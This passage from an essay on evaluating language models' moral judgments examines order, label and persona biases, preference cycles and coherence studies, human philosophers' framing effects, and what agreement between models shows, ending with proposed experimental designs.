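The standard error, which measures the typical size of chance variation, is √(p(1 − p)/100), or about 5 points for each prompt. Two batches of 100 runs with the same prompt could easily differ by 10 points, so the gap between the nurse and the teacher in one column is weak evidence of a real difference. The 20-point gap between the two orders appears for every persona and is far too large to be chance. With 10,000 runs per prompt, the standard error would fall to half a point and the 20-point gap would remain.

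The researcher can average out the effect of order by weighting the two possible orders equally, since there is no reason to favor either.

She can't treat the personas this way. The answer is 70, 60 or 50% depending on which persona she considers neutral, and that choice is a value judgment, much like Carlsmith's choice among reflection procedures. Averaging all three gives 60%, but a panel of two lawyers and a nurse would give 57%, and there is no complete list of personas to average over. She could weight the personas by their share of hospital staff if she wanted to forecast staff opinion, but those shares don't determine what the doctor should do. Leaving out the persona doesn't help either, because a prompt without one has its own effect on the verdict.

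Changing the order moves the result by 20 points, and so does replacing the nurse with the lawyer. So she can't tell from the size of an effect whether to average it out.

### How many biases can one question have?

Reversing the order cancels only the bias toward a position. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, looked for other biases in ten recent models, using 20 well-known moral dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. Someone who says yes when asked whether she approves of an act should say no when asked whether she opposes it, but models often give the same answer to both questions. A model could be biased toward the word "yes", its position on the page or the verdict it expresses.

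Huang's scale runs from −1 (always answering no to both questions) to +1 (always answering yes to both). Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91 when "yes" was listed first, which by Huang's formula implies −0.49 when "no" was listed first. Half the difference between these scores, −0.21, is the effect of position. Their average, −0.70, is the effect of the word or of the verdict it expresses. Huang separated these two by replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. Sonnet then showed almost no preference for the affirmative verdict (+0.04), so the word itself probably caused the −0.70 average.

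GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had the opposite problem. It scored −0.08 in the ordinary comparison, but with neutral labels its answers leaned strongly toward the affirmative verdict (+0.42). It tended to affirm whichever position the question named, whether approval or opposition. Yes-or-no questions alone would have placed it among the most reliable models.

All 23 configurations that Huang tested had at least one such bias, and more reasoning changed the biases without removing them. However, the models' views were fairly consistent when they stated their decisions in free text, which another model then classified, instead of choosing from fixed answers. The classified decisions largely matched the models' numerical ratings of the two options, with a median correlation of 0.87. Much of the inconsistency therefore comes from the answer format. Consistency doesn't make the underlying views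 wise, and models may have firmer views on famous dilemmas than on new ones.

A small bias can also mean only that the case was easy. Huang models the probability of choosing an option as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ ± m)/s)

where θ is the model's stance, m is the push from the format and s is how gradually the model's choices respond to its stance. The table shows the result for m = 0.1 and s = 0.25.

| Stance toward A (θ) | Format favors A | Format favors B |
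|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 83% |
| 0.75 | 97% | 93% |

The top row matches the invented lawyer, who is evenly balanced. Further down, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 4, although the push from the format stays the same. A model whose verdicts rarely change may therefore be as easy to push as one whose verdicts change more often, but have been tested on clearer cases.

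### Do models have settled values?

If a model has settled values, we should be able to rank outcomes by how much it prefers them. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the simulated citizens' assembly, tested this with 500 outcomes and 23 models. The researchers showed each model pairs of outcomes and asked which it preferred. They then checked random groups of three outcomes for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of such groups. The rate fell as models became more capable and was below 1% in the largest ones. A single ranking also predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

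Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair of outcomes in both orders and averaged the results. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often chose the option labeled A in either order, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favored B. They interpret this as a way to express indifference when forced to choose, because averaging the orders made the rankings fit the models' choices much better. But averaging would improve the fit whatever caused the bias toward one label. A model that was indifferent between two outcomes and one that had no settled view of them could both answer A every time, and averaging would put both at 50%.

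*Incoherent Values?* reached a less favorable conclusion with outcomes from the same collection. Its researchers wrote three better and three worse versions of each of 100 outcomes, then compared all seven versions with 30 fixed alternatives. Someone who prefers a small raise to a week's vacation should also prefer a large raise to the vacation, so an outcome's share of wins should never fall as the outcome improves. Across 16 model configurations, this held for only 59.5% of the comparisons on average, ranging from 10 to 80%. The models could tell which version was better, since they chose it 97% of the time when comparing two versions directly.

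Not all of these failures are cycles. If the small raise beats the vacation in 90% of trials and the large raise beats it in 80%, the model has failed the test but still prefers both raises to the vacation. There is a cycle only if the large raise loses to the vacation more often than it wins, so the share of comparisons with a cycle is probably well below the 40% that failed.

Larger models did not do consistently better on this test. Without reasoning, the smallest GPT-5.4 model passed 25% of the time, the middle one 54% and the largest 41%. Reasoning raised all three scores by 17 to 33 percentage points, but lowered GLM-4.5's from 80% to 71%.

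### Ranking seven moral wrongs

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, applied a stricter test to moral choices. They showed five models pairs of wrongs, such as a boy throwing rocks at cows and a student copying answers on an exam, and asked which was worse. The wrongs came in six sets, ranging from more to less serious. Each set had one wrong for each of seven moral principles, which makes 21 pairs. Each model saw every pair in both orders, giving 60 sets of choices across the five models. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of sampling answers, so sampling variation did not affect the results.

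In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more probable answers fitted a single ranking of the seven wrongs. Random choices would do so about 0.24% of the time. Only 8 sets also had a probability of at least 90% for every one of those answers.

Reversing the order of the two wrongs in each comparison changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented one, in 26 of 30 cases. Some changes were minor, such as two neighboring wrongs swapping places in GPT-5.2's most serious set. But one of Gemini 2.5 Flash's rankings almost reversed, with physical harm moving from first to last. A model that chose mainly by position would produce this kind of reversal, and it could still pass the test in each order separately. If the researchers list the seven wrongs and always show the earlier one first, a model that always answers "1" will reproduce their list as a perfect ranking.

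Models can have few cycles and still often fail to produce a ranking, because a set of seven wrongs contains 35 groups of three and one cycle is enough to fail. Models failed in 24 of 60 sets, though the published results list only 39 cycles in 2,100 groups, or 1.9%. GPT-5.2 had 2 in 420, or about 0.5%, which is consistent with Mazeika and colleagues' result that large models have cycles less than 1% of the time. Even a rate of 0.5% would mean more than 100,000 cycles among 500 outcomes, which contain about 20.7 million groups of three. The two papers differ more on how much incoherence is acceptable than on how models behave.

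A few cycles are harder to dismiss. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 both ranked the same three wrongs in a cycle in both orders: interrupting a mayor's speech, telling a woman she looks like her overweight bulldog, and publicly vowing, as a former general, never to buy American products. Neither sampling variation nor order can explain this. The models may have no settled ranking of the three, or each comparison may draw attention to different features.

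### What averaging hides

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all the sets and both orders, four of the five models fitted a single ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. The researchers call this an artifact and say that the averaged rankings match none of the individual sets. Their results support this for three of the four models, but GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is the same as its ranking for the fourth set in both orders.

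Averaging can also create a cycle. In one condition of an example from the paper, a model prefers X to Y 90% of the time, Y to Z 60% and X to Z 90%. In another condition, the figures are 20%, 90% and 0%. The preferences in each condition fit a consistent ranking, but the averages are 55%, 75% and 45%, so X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. Averaging over the order is reasonable for the single question about the doctor, but needs more care when ranking many options.

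| Study | What its method can miss |
|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Order effects, which averaging turns into indifference, and cycles among a few closely matched options |
| *Incoherent Values?* | Cycles among unrelated outcomes, since the 30 alternatives never face one another |
| Wasson and colleagues | The effect of reasoning, which they had to switch off, and the difference between a near tie and a serious conflict |

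Coherence doesn't show whose values a model has, either. Mazeika and colleagues had one Llama model answer as various American politicians, with prompts as short as "You are Joe Biden." The preferences of the simulated Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those of the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 0.13 with those of the simulated Donald Trump. One model can therefore produce very different sets of values. Even if each set were perfectly coherent, that would be no reason to prefer one to another, just as it is no reason to prefer the nurse to the lawyer.

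### Are people any steadier?

Defenders of models can reply that people are just as easily swayed. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of presentation affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. Their 2015 follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, found that philosophers were still biased when given a better chance to resist.

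The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Everyone rated a case in which someone flips a switch to divert a runaway boxcar, killing one person instead of five. They also rated a case in which someone stops the boxcar by pushing a hiker into its path or by dropping a person through a trapdoor. The scale ran from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Ratings for flipping the switch averaged 3.2 when that case came first and 4.2 when it came second. Of the participants who saw the pushing case, 24% rated it the same as the switch case when the switch came first, and 45% did when the push came first.

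Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not find a smaller order effect in this group, or among philosophers who said they had expertise or a stable opinion on the issue. Among professors who specialized in ethics, 26% rated the two cases equally when they saw them in one order, and 56% did in the other.

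The wording also affected philosophers' choices. Given a safe and a risky way to save lives, 79% chose the risky one when the options were stated as how many people would die, but only 32% did when they were stated as how many would be saved.

Studies of people do not always find order effects. In 2012, 62% of philosophers endorsed the principle that killing someone as a means is worse than killing as a side effect after seeing cases in one order, and 46% did after seeing them in the other. In the follow-up, the figures were 59% and 62%, which did not differ significantly. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) found no order effect in any of 25 scenarios, but it varied whether people answered questions about a case before or after judging it, rather than the order of the cases. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later research has confirmed that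 moral philosophers are as susceptible as other people.

Part of the order effect may be reasonable. Someone who has just condemned pushing the hiker may notice that flipping the switch also kills one person to save five, and judge it more harshly to be consistent. In reflective equilibrium, people are supposed to make this kind of adjustment. But people who started with the switch judged pushing only slightly less harshly, rating it 5.2 instead of 5.5. Trying to be consistent may therefore lead people to different conclusions depending on where they begin.

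Comparing these figures with the rates at which models change their verdicts can't tell us whether models are worse than people. Each participant saw only one order, so a gap of 21 points means that at least 21% of people would have answered differently in the other order, and possibly more, since some may have moved the opposite way. Wasson and colleagues consider the general comparison unsettled, but for yes-or-no questions Huang cites earlier research in which models were far more inconsistent than people. The reply that models are no worse is therefore unproven for order and probably false for at least one other effect.

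Even if it were true, it would be a weak defense of using models for idealized reflection, which is supposed to improve on what people think after a minute or two. The experiments with philosophers are a reason to doubt brief human reflection as well. One advantage of models is that a researcher can start a new conversation for each order of the cases, whereas a philosopher can't forget the first case before judging the second. This is like the amnesia that Sobel imagined for his ideal advisor, except that the memories don't return later. But a popular model's bias can push millions of users in the same direction.

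### Does agreement show that models discovered something?

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar preferences. Four models from different companies also agreed in Wasson and colleagues' averaged results, ranking physical harm first and disloyalty last, as most people did in an earlier study. This agreement does not necessarily mean that the models independently discovered which wrongs are worse.

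Mazeika and colleagues suggest a simpler cause, that large models learn from much of the same text. The choice of examples may also have contributed in the ranking experiment. In every set, people had rated the example of physical harm as more serious than the example of disloyalty, so a model that ranked by seriousness alone could have put the two principles in the same places.

Shared training can make agreement between models much weaker evidence that their answer is correct. Suppose a yes-or-no moral question has a correct answer, and five models each have a 70% chance of finding it. If they err independently, they will all be right 16.8% of the time and all wrong 0.2% of the time, so a unanimous answer is correct about 99% of the time. If they all copy one source, they will always agree and still be right only 70% of the time. If they copy the source on half of the questions and answer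 independently on the rest, a unanimous answer is correct about 74% of the time, only slightly more often than a single model's answer.

Models trained on the same text can all be right, as they are when they agree that 7 × 8 is 56. But we can check multiplication without consulting the text, and we have no equally independent way to check moral conclusions. Because the text contains the reflections of many people, a model's agreement with it is some evidence for a moral conclusion, but agreement from four more models trained on the same text adds little.

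Agreement between models would be better evidence if they had learned from different text, started from different values and reached a conclusion that most of their training text contradicted. For example, it would be striking if several models trained only on writing from societies that accepted slavery all concluded, after reflection, that slavery was wrong. Researchers would still need to rule out a common influence, such as later training by the same company or a prompt that hinted at the answer.

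### Designs that could separate the explanations

No single test distinguishes all four explanations, but a researcher could combine several in one experiment.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling variation | Repeat identical prompts many times, or read the probabilities directly | The difference disappears |
| Flawed question | Vary order, labels and approve/oppose wording separately, then compare with ratings and free text | The formats agree once the biases cancel |
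| No settled values | Compare several sound formats and look for cycles that recur | The verdicts still conflict, and no ranking or stated reason accounts for them |
| Open question | Strengthen the case for each side in steps, and vary the starting values and the reflection procedure | The verdict follows the reasons, but close cases depend on the persona or procedure |

Combining two orders, two sets of labels, two wordings and three personas gives 24 prompts for the question about the doctor. Running each prompt 100 times makes 2,400 runs. An experiment with 50 such questions would need 120,000 runs, less than a tenth of the number Huang used.

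The hardest task is to tell whether a result near 50% means that the model has no settled values or that its values leave the question open. The researcher could vary the daughter's risk of having the disease. If the nurse, the teacher and the lawyer each became steadily more willing to tell her as the risk rose from 5% to 50% to 95%, the model would be responding to a relevant reason, even if the personas switched at different risk levels. If support for telling her instead went from 30% to 70% and back to 40% as the risk rose, and did so again in other formats, it would be hard to attribute any settled view to the model.

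She would also need questions on which reflective people agree. *Incoherent Values?* made a start by comparing topics. It found that models did worst on religion and personal freedom, and attributes this to real moral disagreement in the training text. But religion had only one set of versions and personal freedom had three, so a few badly worded statements could explain the result. A better comparison would use dozens of questions of each kind, matched by how evenly the model's first answers were split, because the same bias has a larger effect on close cases whatever the topic.

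These tests are still necessary after a model has been trained to ignore the order. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, a model trained this way became less sensitive to order but probably more dependent on the user's framing. Researchers should therefore test for new biases as well as the one they have reduced.

If the personas still disagree after each has considered the others' best reasons, the researcher can report all three results and explain what each persona weighs most heavily, such as the daughter's health or the father's privacy. Reporting only the average of 60% would hide the unresolved disagreement.
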